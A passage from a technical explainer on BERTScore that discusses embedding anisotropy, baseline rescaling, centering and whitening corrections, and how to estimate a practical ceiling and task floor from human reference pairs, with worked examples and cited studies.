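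Rudman and colleagues propose IsoScore, a measure based on variance alone. It runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the fraction of dimensions that the vectors use evenly. GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT all scored below 0.18, so their embeddings are more uneven than earlier work had suggested. However, the unevenness didn't increase in deeper layers, and Rudman and colleagues reject the popular description of embeddings as a "narrow cone". They also think some earlier estimates were noisy because they came from as few as 1,000 pairs. With 250,000 pairs, the average cosines were much lower than previously reported.

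The choice of definition hardly matters for the level of a BERTScore. The score is an average of cosines, so a high average cosine raises it regardless of the variance. The objection matters more for attempts to correct the score, because a correction can bring the average cosine down to 0 while a few dimensions still determine which tokens count as similar.

Recent measurements confirm that average cosines are high in these models. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, compared 2,000 vectors from the last layer of each model and found averages of 0.821 for BERT, 0.954 for RoBERTa and 0.997 for GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel found lower values for the same layers: 0.370, 0.745 and 0.885. The two studies used different texts and sampling methods, which may explain the gap, but the three models rank in the same order in both. In the 2026 study, a BERT model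 trained further to pull matching sentences together and push other sentences apart averaged only 0.386, and a RoBERTa model with the same training averaged 0.475. Anisotropy therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

### How taking the best match raises the score

Anisotropy raises the average cosine between tokens. BERTScore values tend to be higher than that average because, for each token, the metric keeps only the highest cosine with any token in the other text.

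Suppose the cosines between unrelated tokens are spread evenly between 0.65 and 0.85, with an average of 0.75. If a token has n possible partners and their cosines are independent, the best one lies on average n/(n + 1) of the way up the range:

average best match = 0.65 + 0.20 × n/(n + 1)

| Tokens in the other text | Average best match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.810 |
| 9 | 0.830 |
| 19 | 0.840 |
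| 99 | 0.848 |

The texts are unrelated in every row, and the average cosine is always 0.75. The best match rises only because there are more tokens to choose from, and most of the rise comes early. Real cosines aren't independent or evenly spread, so the numbers are only illustrative. Longer texts are also more likely to share common words and punctuation, which further improves the chance of good matches.

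A longer candidate gives each reference token more possible matches, which tends to raise recall, and a longer reference tends to raise precision in the same way. Two long texts on unrelated subjects can therefore get a higher F1 than two short unrelated texts.

In BERT and RoBERTa, each token's vector depends on the words after it as well as those before it. Adding a sentence to a candidate therefore changes the vectors of the existing tokens, and some of their matches may get worse. In a causal model such as GPT-2, a token's vector depends only on what comes before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier vectors, and recall can only rise or stay the same.

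Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, measured the effect in search engines that use the same operation. These engines find the best match in a document for each query token and add up the match scores, which amounts to BERTScore recall without dividing by the number of tokens. The researchers pooled 56,718 passages from 13 datasets and ran 649 queries. For each passage length, they estimated how much adding a passage of that length would worsen the ranking.

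With a causal model, longer passages did more harm across almost the whole range of lengths. With two models that read in both directions, the bias appeared only at the extremes, where very short passages did less harm than chance would predict and very long ones did more. A model that compresses each passage into a single vector showed no significant bias. BERTScore's usual encoders read in both directions, so the effect is probably modest for texts of ordinary length and more serious when lengths differ widely. However, the tested models were trained for search, so the size of the effect may differ for BERTScore.

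Edy and colleagues also checked whether the second-best and later matches contain information that the maximum discards. These matches did on one dataset of arguments, but there was no consistent pattern across all 13 datasets. The maximum seems to be a reasonable summary of the token similarities, at least for search, even though it overstates how high they are.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) explain the inflation another way in *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance*. Optimal matching spreads the weight of the reference tokens over the candidate tokens to maximize total similarity, with the requirement that every candidate token receives an equal amount. BERTScore recall is the maximum without that requirement. Dropping a requirement can never lower a maximum, so recall is always at least as high as the optimal matching score on the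 same cosines. In the three-by-two example from the previous section, recall was 0.90, while optimal matching gives 0.888 because half the weight of reference token 3 has to go to its worse match.

### The rescaling formula

Rescaling moves the average score of random sentence pairs to 0 and leaves 1 where it is. If x is the raw score and b the baseline, the rescaled score is:

x̂ = (x − b) / (1 − b)

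To find b, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and averaged their BERTScores. According to the paper, they used a million pairs for each language and model, but their note on rescaling describes half a million pairs made from a million sentences. Either number is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The pairs had almost no words in common, and their BLEU scores were around 0.

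The software has separate baselines for each language, model and layer, and for precision, recall and F1. An example in the documentation by Zhang and colleagues makes it possible to work out the values for English. Solving the formula for b gives:

b = (x − x̂) / (1 − x̂)

| | Raw score | Rescaled score | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.957378 | 0.747044 | 0.8315 |
| Recall | 0.961325 | 0.770484 | 0.8315 |
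| F1 | 0.959333 | 0.759045 | 0.8312 |

The rescaled F1 is slightly higher than 0.7586, the harmonic mean of the rescaled precision and recall, because the program computes F1 from the raw values and then rescales it with F1's own baseline.

With b = 0.8312, raw F1 scores change as follows:

| Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.18 |
| 0.8312 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 |
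| 1 | 1 |

After rescaling, the usual band from 0.85 to 0.95 runs from 0.11 to 0.70. Every difference grows by a factor of 1/(1 − b), or about 5.9, including differences due to chance. A gap of 0.002 between two systems becomes a gap of 0.012, which looks more impressive but is no better supported. Percentage comparisons are even more misleading. If two texts score 0.95 and 0.90, the first score is 6% higher than the second before rescaling and 73% higher afterwards.

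Zhang and colleagues call b an empirical lower bound, but it is an average, so many random pairs score below it and get negative rescaled scores. A small negative score means the two texts match slightly less well than the average random pair.

The baseline b varies considerably between setups. The scores of the English-to-German system in the previous section imply a b of about 0.61 for multilingual BERT, instead of 0.83. It can also differ between accounts of the same setup. In the note on rescaling, the average RoBERTa-large score for German-to-English translations falls from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a b of 0.838. A b of 0.8312 would have given 0.592. The baseline may have changed between the note and the example, or the note may use a slightly different configuration. Anyone who publishes rescaled scores should also give the raw ones so that readers can recover b.

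### When the formula gives the right answer

Subtracting b and dividing by 1 − b may look arbitrary, but under one simple assumption it undoes anisotropy exactly. Assume that every token's vector has length 1 and consists of two parts at right angles to each other. One is a component that all tokens share, and the other is specific to the token:

**x**ᵢ = √a **c** + √(1 − a) **r**ᵢ

Here **c** and **r**ᵢ have length 1, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every token. Because the two parts are at right angles, the cosine of two tokens is:

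**x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ = a + (1 − a) (**r**ᵢ · **r**ⱼ)

For unrelated tokens the specific parts have a cosine of 0, so the whole cosine is a. If the specific parts have a similarity of s, the cosine is a + (1 − a)s. Setting b equal to a and applying the formula gives:

(a + (1 − a)s − a) / (1 − a) = s

With a = 0.8, for example, two tokens whose specific parts have a similarity s of 0.5 get a raw cosine of 0.9, and rescaling turns it back into 0.5. Greedy matching picks the same partner for each token with or without the shared component, because a higher s always means a higher raw cosine. Precision and recall are averages, so rescaling them gives the same result as rescaling each match. This is only approximately true for F1, because it is a harmonic mean.

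In practice b isn't equal to a, because the program computes it from the best matches in random sentences. Let s₀ be the average similarity of those matches after the shared component has been removed. Then b = a + (1 − a)s₀, and the formula gives:

x̂ = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Rescaling completely removes both the shared component and the typical gain from choosing the best match. This works as intended if s₀ is the same for the texts being scored as for the random sentences, but it won't be if the texts are much longer. Suppose s₀ is 0.2 for single sentences and 0.3 for long reports. Two unrelated reports would then get a rescaled score of (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.13, although they have no more in common than the random sentences do.

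Texts from a single task usually also share vocabulary and format, which raises their scores further. The baseline from random web sentences is therefore not a substitute for a floor built from the task's own texts. The software accepts custom baseline files, so a user can replace b with another value.

### When the shared part varies

The derivation assumes that *a* is the same for every token. In BERT and RoBERTa, removing the dominant dimensions changes which pairs are similar, which suggests that *a* often varies between tokens.

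Suppose half the tokens have a = 0.9 and the other half have a = 0.6. The cosine of two tokens is now:

√(aᵢaⱼ) + √((1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)) s

Two unrelated tokens with a = 0.9 have a cosine of 0.9. Two related tokens with a = 0.6 and s = 0.5 have a cosine of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the unrelated pair looks more similar. The average cosine over all combinations of unrelated tokens is about 0.74. Rescaling with that baseline gives 0.61 for the unrelated pair and 0.22 for the related pair, but the right values would be 0 and 0.5.

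Changing b cannot correct the order of the pairs, because the formula applies the same correction to both. The error might also cause BERTScore to match a token with an unrelated one that has a large shared component. Rescaling can't fix this because it happens after matching.

An experiment by Ono and colleagues is consistent with distortions of this kind. They studied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures, for instance, whether flower names lie closer to pleasant words than insect names do. WEAT divides differences between average cosines by a standard deviation, so if anisotropy only shifted and squeezed all the cosines equally, both effects would cancel out and correcting for it would change nothing. But when they corrected the embeddings, 22 of 70 results gained or lost statistical significance. The correction also altered other features of the embeddings, so anisotropy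 may not account for all 22.

It isn't clear how much this harms BERTScore. Timkey and van Schijndel looked at random pairs of tokens, whereas BERTScore uses the best matches and averages them over a whole text. Averaging should cancel some of the error. The metric also ranked translations fairly well in the tests described earlier, which would be unlikely if a few meaningless dimensions had determined the matches.

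### What rescaling leaves unchanged

For a fixed setup, b is a constant, so rescaling is a linear change with a positive slope. It keeps systems in the same order and, for the reasons given in the previous section, leaves correlations with human ratings unchanged. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that rescaling is only meant to make the scores easier to read. If a study reports that rescaling improved agreement with human judgments, it probably also changed something else or pooled scores from several languages or models with different baselines.

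Rescaling also corrects only the low end of the scale. It changes the score of random sentences from 0.83 to 0, but an identical text still scores 1, a value that people who write an equally good answer in their own words almost never reach. A rescaled score of 0.60 is therefore 60% of the way from random sentences to a word-for-word copy, not to a perfect answer. The formula gives no information about where acceptable answers fall in that range.

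### Correcting the embeddings instead

Rescaling can't fix the matches, so some researchers correct the vectors before computing cosines. The simplest method is centering, which subtracts the average vector from every token's vector. In the toy example, "bus" was (3, 1, 0) and "violin" was (3, 0, 1). If the average over all tokens is (3, 0, 0), centering leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.

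Chen, Ding and colleagues applied centering to BERTScore itself, first comparing three averages to subtract. Subtracting the mean of the numbers within each vector did almost nothing. Subtracting the average vector of each sentence removed what its words had in common, including information about the sentence that a similarity metric needs. Subtracting the average over the whole corpus worked best, and an average over each batch of texts approximated it closely with less computation.

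They then tested batch centering on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using BERT and RoBERTa in both sizes. For RoBERTa-large they used layer 19, close to BERTScore's default. Centering raised the Pearson correlation with human ratings by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale and the rank correlation by 3.0, averaged over the models and several metrics, including BERTScore. It also helped on translations from WMT17 and WMT18. These gains are modest, but linear rescaling can't raise either correlation.

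Centering removes a constant component but doesn't help much if a dimension varies widely around its average. Standardizing also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that no dimension can dominate through size alone. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections on four sets of word pairs with human similarity ratings. Standardizing was the most reliable and improved agreement with the ratings in nearly all layers; the exceptions were early layers of BERT. Centering alone also worked well in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary the most.

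After these corrections, the last layers agreed with human judgments about as well as the middle ones. BERTScore may agree less well with human ratings when it uses the last layers because a few dimensions obscure information that is still there. If so, choosing a middle layer is partly a way to avoid those dimensions.

Whitening is the most thorough correction. It removes the correlations between dimensions as well and gives the vectors the same variance in every direction, so it satisfies the definition that Rudman and colleagues defend. Ono and colleagues found that it brought the average cosine of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 down to 0.002 or less. Its effect on agreement with human ratings was less consistent:

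| Model | Word pairs (SimLex-999), before and after | Sentence pairs (STS-B), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.412, 0.465 | 0.633, 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.266, 0.457 | 0.650, 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.097, 0.411 | 0.428, 0.596 |

All three models improved on words, but only GPT-2 improved on sentences. This may be because whitening enlarges low-variance dimensions, some of which contain mostly noise.

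Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found a clearer disadvantage. They whitened sentence embeddings from eight models and used them to classify texts in seven datasets. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations. Average accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for the much larger LLaMA. On sentence similarity, whitening helped BERT and LLaMA but not models already trained to produce good sentence embeddings. Distributing variance more evenly evidently does not always make embeddings represent meaning better.

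Both whitening studies compared single vectors for words or sentences rather than matching tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about BERTScore. Centering has the best direct support, but it changes the metric. The published baselines no longer apply to centered vectors, and the scores depend on the texts used to compute the average, so a centered score isn't comparable with an ordinary BERTScore from another study.

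## Estimating a practical ceiling from reference pairs

Rescaling moves the bottom of the scale but leaves the top at 1. To learn what good answers score, one has to collect pairs of texts that people accept as equivalent and compute their BERTScores.

### Why 1 is the wrong target

An F1 of 1 requires a perfect match for every token in both texts. Only identical texts achieve this, apart from texts that differ only beyond the length limit. Even moving a phrase lowers the score, because a token's embedding depends on the tokens around it.

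Two summaries of the same decision can tell a reader the same thing in different words and a different order, as in "The council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to close Mill Street bridge for repairs" and "Mill Street bridge will shut for repair work after a 7–2 council vote on Monday". Longer texts also differ in detail. One writer may mention the cost of the repairs and another the detour, and both summaries can be good.

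The practical ceiling, c, is the average score of pairs that people accept as equivalent. For N pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) it is:

c = (1/N) Σᵢ F1(aᵢ, bᵢ)

All settings and the number of references must match those used for the system's scores. The value of c then depends mainly on which pairs are averaged.

### What each kind of pair measures

| Pair | What the texts share besides their content | Expected c | Question it answers |
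|---|---|---|---|
| A reference and its paraphrase | Order, technical terms and level of detail | Highest | What does the reference score after rewording? |
| A reference and its back-translation | Most of the order and detail | High | How much does light, automatic rewording cost? |
| Two people's independent descriptions of the same thing | Subject and usually genre | Lower | How alike are texts by competent writers who work separately? |
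| Two documents that reached the same idea separately | Perhaps some vocabulary of the field | Lowest | What does a shared idea score when little else is shared? |

Paraphrases are the easiest to get, because a language model can produce thousands of them. But a paraphraser works from the finished text and tends to keep its structure, which a system that never saw the reference can't do. Machine paraphrases may also stay closer to the original than human ones. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) took 500 originals with human paraphrases from the paraphrase collection PPDB and had GPT-3 and T5 each paraphrase half of the originals. The average BERTScore with the original was 0.76 for the human paraphrases and 0.79 for the machine ones, so a ceiling based on the machine paraphrases would be 0.03 higher.

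Back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back again, needs no human writer, but someone still has to check the results for translation errors. It may also change the wording more than the table suggests. *ParaSCI* (Dong, Wan and Cao, 2021) measured word overlap in several paraphrase datasets by computing BLEU between the two sentences of each pair. ParaNMT-50M, which pairs English sentences with machine translations of their foreign-language counterparts, had a BLEU of 28.6 out of 100. This was slightly below the 32.0 for captions that different people had written for the same photographs. Captions are short and tend to use the same few words, which may explain their higher overlap. BERTScore could rank the two kinds of pair differently, so it's better to measure c for each kind than to rely on the expected ranking.

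Independent descriptions are usually the fairest comparison for a system that also works without seeing the reference, but the two writers may disagree about the content. *Beyond Imitation* compared human reviews of the same machine-learning papers with each other, using RoBERTa-large and rescaling. The scores were about 0.12 to 0.18, which correspond to raw scores of roughly 0.85 to 0.86 if the baseline is the 0.8312 derived earlier. The study attributes the low values to diversity in how reviewers interpret and respond to a paper. These scores show how similar two reviews of the same paper usually are. Estimating the score for two reviews that raise the same objections would require selecting pairs whose objections match.

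Documents whose authors reached the same idea separately are the hardest to find, because they may use different terms and not cite each other. Dong and colleagues partly solved this problem for single sentences by searching papers for definitions of the same term and for sentences that cite the same earlier work. For example, one paper defines sentence compression as shortening a sentence while keeping its most important information, and another defines it as removing extraneous words while preserving the meaning. These pairs come from different authors, but they share a named topic, and the authors may have read the same sources. For whole documents, an expert would probably have to identify the shared idea.

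The search for such pairs should use something other than BERTScore, such as a shared term, a shared citation or an expert's knowledge. Filtering by score would make the estimate of c circular, because it removes every low-scoring pair, including the equivalent ones. Dong and colleagues kept definitions only if their BERTScore was above 0.6 and other pairs only if it was above 0.7, which was reasonable for building training data.

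### The researcher-profile study

Liang and colleagues' study of scientists' profiles, mentioned at the start, shows the value and the limits of a paraphrase ceiling. It covers 167 faculty members at Columbia University's medical center. GPT-4o-mini generated two profiles of each person, one from the subject headings of their publications and the other from the abstracts. The same model wrote the paraphrases.

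| Text compared with the scientist's own profile | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile from subject headings | 0.584 | 0.509 | 0.542 |
| Profile from abstracts | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.555 |
| Paraphrase of the scientist's profile | | | 0.851 |

All the scores use the basic English BERT. As a target, 0.851 is more realistic than 1.

But the paraphrases had a large advantage. In the published example, the paraphrase covers nearly the same points in nearly the same order and keeps phrases such as "human phenotyping". It also slightly changes the meaning, from "all the studies" in a clinical-trial registry to "various studies". Someone writing a profile from the publications alone would have to guess which topics the scientist would emphasize, so their text would very likely score below 0.851. The study has no such texts, so nobody knows how much lower the score would be.

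Liang and colleagues interpret the gap of nearly 0.30 as a sign that language models struggle with the kind of abstraction human authors achieve. Their human evaluation gives this some support, since evaluators rated the human-written profiles higher on every aspect of quality for 18 of the researchers. However, part of the gap must come from the choice of topics, and part may come from length. The method based on subject headings specified just two sentences, whereas 144 of the 167 human profiles had at least 100 words. A paraphrase is about as long as its original, so it doesn't lose recall by being shorter.

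### From pairs to an estimate

A sound estimate takes six steps.

1. Choose pairs that fit the question, without looking at their BERTScores.
2. Ask people to check that the texts in each pair are equivalent.
3. Match the pairs to the system's outputs in length, format and style.
4. Score them with the system's settings.
5. Report the spread of the scores as well as their average.
6. Calculate an interval for the average by bootstrapping.

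For the second step, Dong and colleagues offer a usable scale from 1 to 5. A pair gets 5 if the sentences have exactly the same meaning and details, 4 if only unimportant details differ, and 3 if important information is missing or slightly different. Three people rated each sampled pair. Even after the similarity filters, the average rating was 4.17 for pairs from computational linguistics papers and 3.94 for pairs from a broader set of sciences, so some pairs must have been less than equivalent. A researcher estimating c could require an average of at least 4 for each pair and report how many failed.

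Length matters because extra content lowers the score even when everything in the shorter text has a counterpart in the longer one. Dong and colleagues describe a short sentence saying that rationales are never given during training, and a longer one that says the same and then explains what guides the training instead. Their sentence embeddings had a similarity of 0.88, below the first filter's cut-off of 0.931, so the filter would have discarded the pair. If a system writes 100-word summaries and the reference pairs are single sentences, c may be too high or too low for that system.

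Format can matter just as much. In *AI in Dental Radiology*, a senior physician wrote the reference reports in a shared template so that differences in structure wouldn't bias the comparison with ChatGPT's reports. This is a sensible precaution, but a shared template also gives the texts words in common. The pairs used for c and the unrelated texts used for the task floor should therefore follow the template too.

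*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* shows how BERTScore can mislead without such comparisons. Its report generator got a higher BERTScore than the one published for a much larger model trained on far more real clinical data. The paper attributes this to template overlap rather than a better system, and describes its own report scores as "uninterpretable without baselines". It also withdraws an earlier conclusion that the method produced clinically coherent text.

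Bootstrapping estimates how much c would vary with a different sample of pairs. Each repetition draws N pairs at random, with replacement, from the original N and averages their scores. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If several pairs come from the same document, their scores aren't independent, so each repetition should draw whole documents instead.

### A worked example

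Suppose a system summarizes council meetings, and two clerks have independently summarized twelve of them. A reader checks the clerks' summaries and rejects two pairs because one clerk left out a vote. The other ten pairs have these invented F1 scores:

0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.87, 0.92, 0.89, 0.90, 0.86, 0.91, 0.89

Their average gives c = 0.893. The standard deviation is 0.019, and the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.90. If the rejected pairs scored 0.84 and 0.85, leaving them in would have lowered c to 0.885.

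The interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range of scores for single pairs. One accepted pair scored 0.86, so a system summary with that score isn't necessarily worse than a clerk's. The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows. With the same spread, it would take about 55 pairs to estimate c to within 0.005 and about 340 to within 0.002.

Suppose that a language model paraphrases the first clerk's summaries and the paraphrases average 0.95. That is a correct ceiling for paraphrasing, but a third clerk who summarized the meetings just as well would probably score about 0.89 and look deficient by comparison. For a system meant to do a clerk's job, 0.893 is the better target.

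### Several references and leave-one-out scoring

When each item has several human references, a practical ceiling can be estimated by scoring them against each other. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) did this for image captions and translations with leave-one-out scoring. It scored each human text as a candidate against the remaining ones and averaged the results. The human texts scored far below the metrics' upper limits, such as 100 for BLEU.

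A human text must be left out of its own references, because it would otherwise match itself and score 1. With k references, that leaves k − 1 to compare it with, but many studies score the system's output against all k. BERTScore keeps the best score across the references, so the extra reference can raise the system's score but not lower it.

The earlier formula for the average best match shows how much it might help. With the same assumptions and scores between 0.86 and 0.92, the best of n scores averages:

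0.86 + 0.06 × n/(n + 1)

This gives 0.890 for one reference, 0.900 for two, 0.908 for four and 0.910 for five. If an item has two references, a system exactly as good as the human writers would appear to beat them by 0.010. With five, the advantage falls to 0.002, which can still matter when systems have close scores.

The remedy is to leave out the same references for the system. For human texts h₁ to hₖ and a system output y, the two scores for an item are:

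human score = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ F1(hᵢ, hⱼ)

system score = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ F1(y, hⱼ)

Averaging the human scores over all items gives c. Here is an invented example for one item with three references:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | – | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| h₂ | 0.90 | – | 0.89 |
| h₃ | 0.87 | 0.89 | – |
| y | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The best matches for the three human texts are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, averaging 0.897. Against all three references, the system scores 0.91 and seems to be 0.013 ahead. The system's best match is 0.88 without h₁ and 0.91 without h₂ or h₃. Its average across the three cases is 0.900, so the lead shrinks to 0.003.

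The comparison in *Beyond Imitation* probably has this mismatch. It scored each system's review against all the human reviews of the same paper. The human scores of 0.12 to 0.18 can't include comparisons of a review with itself, which would have scored 1. If a paper had three human reviews, each human review had two chances of a good match and each system's review had three.

A simpler solution is to set aside one human text from the start. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) did this for 500 images, scoring one human caption and several systems' captions against the same four other human captions. This makes the human and system scores comparable, but using only one human text per image gives a noisier estimate than rotating through all five.

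### Why a system can score above the ceiling

The ceiling c is an average, not a limit, and some human pairs score above it. A system's average can also exceed c in at least two ways.

One is to write a bland, central text. Human writers each add details and phrasings of their own, which lower their scores with each other. A text that contains only what most of them have in common avoids half of these differences. A simplified model with one vector of length 1 per text shows the effect. Let each human vector consist of a shared part and an individual part, all at right angles to each other:

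**h**ᵢ = √c **m** + √(1 − c) **d**ᵢ

Here **m** is the direction of the shared content and **d**ᵢ that of one writer's additions, both of length 1. The cosine between two human texts is then c, but the cosine between **m** and any human text is √c. If c is 0.81, a text that consists only of the shared content scores 0.90 with each human text. BERTScore compares tokens instead of whole texts, so these values won't apply to it, but such a text can still score higher with human texts than they score with each other.

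In the paraphrase experiment described above, machine paraphrases scored higher than the human pairs. The human paraphrases had an average BERTScore of 0.76 with the originals, while the machine paraphrases scored 0.81 with the human ones. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* suggests that the models were imitating the human paraphrases they had received as examples. If the human paraphrases had been the references and 0.76 the ceiling, the models would have exceeded it by 0.05.

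The captioning study shows why such a result doesn't establish that the machine is better. People rated the human captions substantially higher than those of every system, especially for covering what mattered in the image, but the automatic metrics showed no comparable advantage. Human captions ranked 250th on the dataset's public leaderboard, which uses automatic metrics. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* therefore questions claims that captioning systems had matched or surpassed people.

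The other way to exceed c is to copy wording. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, point out that metrics such as BERTScore give a very high score to a "paraphrase" that repeats its input. Copying can also happen when a system has seen the reference in training. Wan and Yu (2026), in *Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models*, compared four systems' translations of the Confucian *Four Books* with two human translations, one of them by the 19th-century missionary James Legge, whose version they note is widespread in digital collections. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest average BERTScore, and one of its published examples, with the refrain "will not intermit his labor", is almost word for word Legge's, an advantage that a modern translator who didn't copy Legge would lack.

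Comparing word overlap helps to detect this. If a system exceeds c and shares many more word sequences with the references than the human texts share with each other, copying is a likely explanation.

Differences in wording also affect how far c can be trusted. Shen and colleagues divided paraphrases of Twitter posts into four groups by how much their wording differed from the reference. Agreement between the metrics and human ratings declined as the wording diverged, and dropped sharply in the most divergent group. The ratings covered overall paraphrase quality, which includes using new words, so they don't measure meaning alone. When they compared paraphrases that differed in meaning but were about equally far from the input in wording, agreement was much better. Differences in BERTScore correlated with differences in human ratings at 0.785 for the Twitter data and 0.576 for a Chinese dataset.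 This supports using reference pairs whose wording differs about as much as the system's output differs from its references.

### The noise ceiling in other sciences

Neuroscientists and psychologists face a similar problem when they test a model against noisy measurements. If a person responds differently to the same picture on two occasions, no model can predict both responses perfectly. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect model could be expected to reach, and compare their model's correlation with that ceiling instead of with 1.

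In the simplest version, each measurement is the sum of a true value t and random noise e, and the noise on different occasions is independent. The correlation between two repeated measurements is the reliability r:

r = var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))

A perfect model predicts t without noise, so its correlation with a single measurement is √r, where r is the correlation between two repetitions of the measurement. If r is 0.64, the ceiling for a model is √0.64 = 0.80. The perfect model agrees with the measurements better than the measurements agree with each other, for the same reason that the central text did better than the human pairs.

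Brain-imaging researchers often use data from several participants to report a lower and an upper estimate of the ceiling. They get the lower estimate by correlating each participant's data with the average of the other participants (a leave-one-out score). They get the upper estimate by including that participant in the average, which raises the correlation because each person's data is partly compared with itself.

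The analogy with BERTScore is limited because measurement noise is error, so averaging many measurements gets closer to the true value, while differences between good writers are often legitimate choices. Wan and Yu found that some systems translated the Confucian term 心 as "mind" and others as "heart". Each word captures part of its meaning, and averaging the two would not give a more accurate translation. It would therefore be wrong to treat √c as the true maximum. The practical ceiling is more like the reliability r than the noise ceiling √r, because it describes how well human texts agree with each other.

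### Missing baselines in translation and medicine

Published human-against-human BERTScores are less common than they should be, even in studies that have the necessary texts. Wan and Yu had two complete human translations of the *Four Books*, by Legge and by Wu Guozhen, whose version appeared in 2012. They planned to use the BERTScore between the two as a natural baseline for how much translations vary. But their results list only the four systems, whose averages were:

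| System | Average BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.896 |
| Google Translate | 0.852 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.834 |
| Ernie Bot-5 | 0.829 |

If Legge's and Wu's translations scored 0.82 against each other, all four systems would be at least as close to the human translations as those are to each other. If they scored 0.92, even DeepSeek would fall short. We can't tell from the table alone which is the case. The human score would also need careful interpretation because the translators worked about 150 years apart and followed different conventions. Translations by two contemporary translators given the same instructions would provide a better ceiling.

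In medicine, *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* uses BERTScore to compare reports that different readers produced for the same 30 cases. Such pairs are right for judging an automatic report writer, provided the readers work independently. If they all edit a draft from the same AI system, the draft's wording will make their reports more alike. The study measures diagnostic accuracy separately, by how many lesions the readers found and how many of their reported lesions were real.

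### Fixed cut-offs

Some researchers use a fixed threshold for a good score instead of estimating a ceiling. All four of Wan and Yu's systems have an F1 above 0.75, which Wan and Yu say is "conventionally associated with high semantic adequacy", but they cite no evidence for the figure.

No single cut-off can work for every setup. With RoBERTa-large, random pairs of English sentences average about 0.83, so a cut-off of 0.75 would accept most unrelated texts. All 32 configurations in *What Comes Next?* would also pass, including those whose stories the LLM judges rated poorly. With the basic BERT, the profiles that Liang and colleagues generated from subject headings averaged 0.542 and would mostly fail, even though about 78% of the human ratings of their overall impression were "good" or "excellent".

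Even within a single setup, a cut-off may fail to separate equivalent pairs from others. Moskvina, Kotnis and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes a Good Paraphrase*, extracted possible paraphrases from German news articles and blogs, and seven reviewers rated how similar the content was. The ratings below run from 0 to 1:

| The two sentences, in English | BERTScore | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|
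| It basically doesn't matter / It makes no difference | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Volkswagen has said it followed all valid rules / Volkswagen is convinced it followed all the rules | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Damage of several hundred euros / Damage of a million euros | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| A fire broke out late on Thursday / A fire broke out late on Monday | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Boys and girls who don't attend primary school / Children who don't attend primary school | 0.93 | 0.90 |

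The second and third pairs have the same BERTScore to two decimals, but the reviewers considered one almost equivalent and the other almost completely different. A cut-off of 0.85 would reject the first three pairs and accept the one with the fire on the wrong day. These pairs show that a cut-off can't replace reading the pairs, but not how often such errors occur, because they come from ten examples that Moskvina and colleagues selected for discussion.

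The cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 in the study by Dong and colleagues have better support, because people rated a sample of the pairs that passed. But those ratings apply to SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text, and to pairs that had already passed another filter. They don't show how many good paraphrases the cut-offs rejected. The researchers chose 0.6 for definitions because definitions express more abstract knowledge, so they needed two cut-offs even within one project.

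Researchers who need a yes-or-no decision can derive their own cut-off. They can have people label pairs from the task as equivalent or not, choose the cut-off using half of the pairs, and use the other half to count how many equivalent pairs it rejects and how many non-equivalent pairs it accepts. The practical ceiling is a poor cut-off because it is an average, and many of the pairs that define it score below it. In the council example, a cut-off of 0.893 would reject five of the ten pairs that the reader accepted.

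## Reading a score between a task's floor and its ceiling

A practical ceiling needs a task floor, which is the average score of texts that lack the wanted equivalence. Rescaling sets 0 at the average for random web sentences, which is too low a floor for texts on a single subject.

### Why random web sentences are too easy to beat

Two texts from the same task can score above the average for random web sentences because they are longer and share a vocabulary and format. For example, the abstracts of two machine-learning papers probably both name a problem, propose a method and report experiments, even if the papers have no findings in common.

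*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect while testing whether language models can predict scientific papers. It compared the abstracts of real AI papers with those of random papers from the same category of arXiv, a preprint server. Precision averaged 0.14 and recall 0.13, apparently after rescaling. The abstracts that GPT-5 predicted also had an average precision of 0.14, which is slightly better than random web sentences would score but no better than random papers from the same category.

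Ideally, the floor texts share everything with the reference except the thing that the score is supposed to detect. Different floors therefore suit different claims:

| Texts used for the floor | What a score above the floor suggests |
|---|---|
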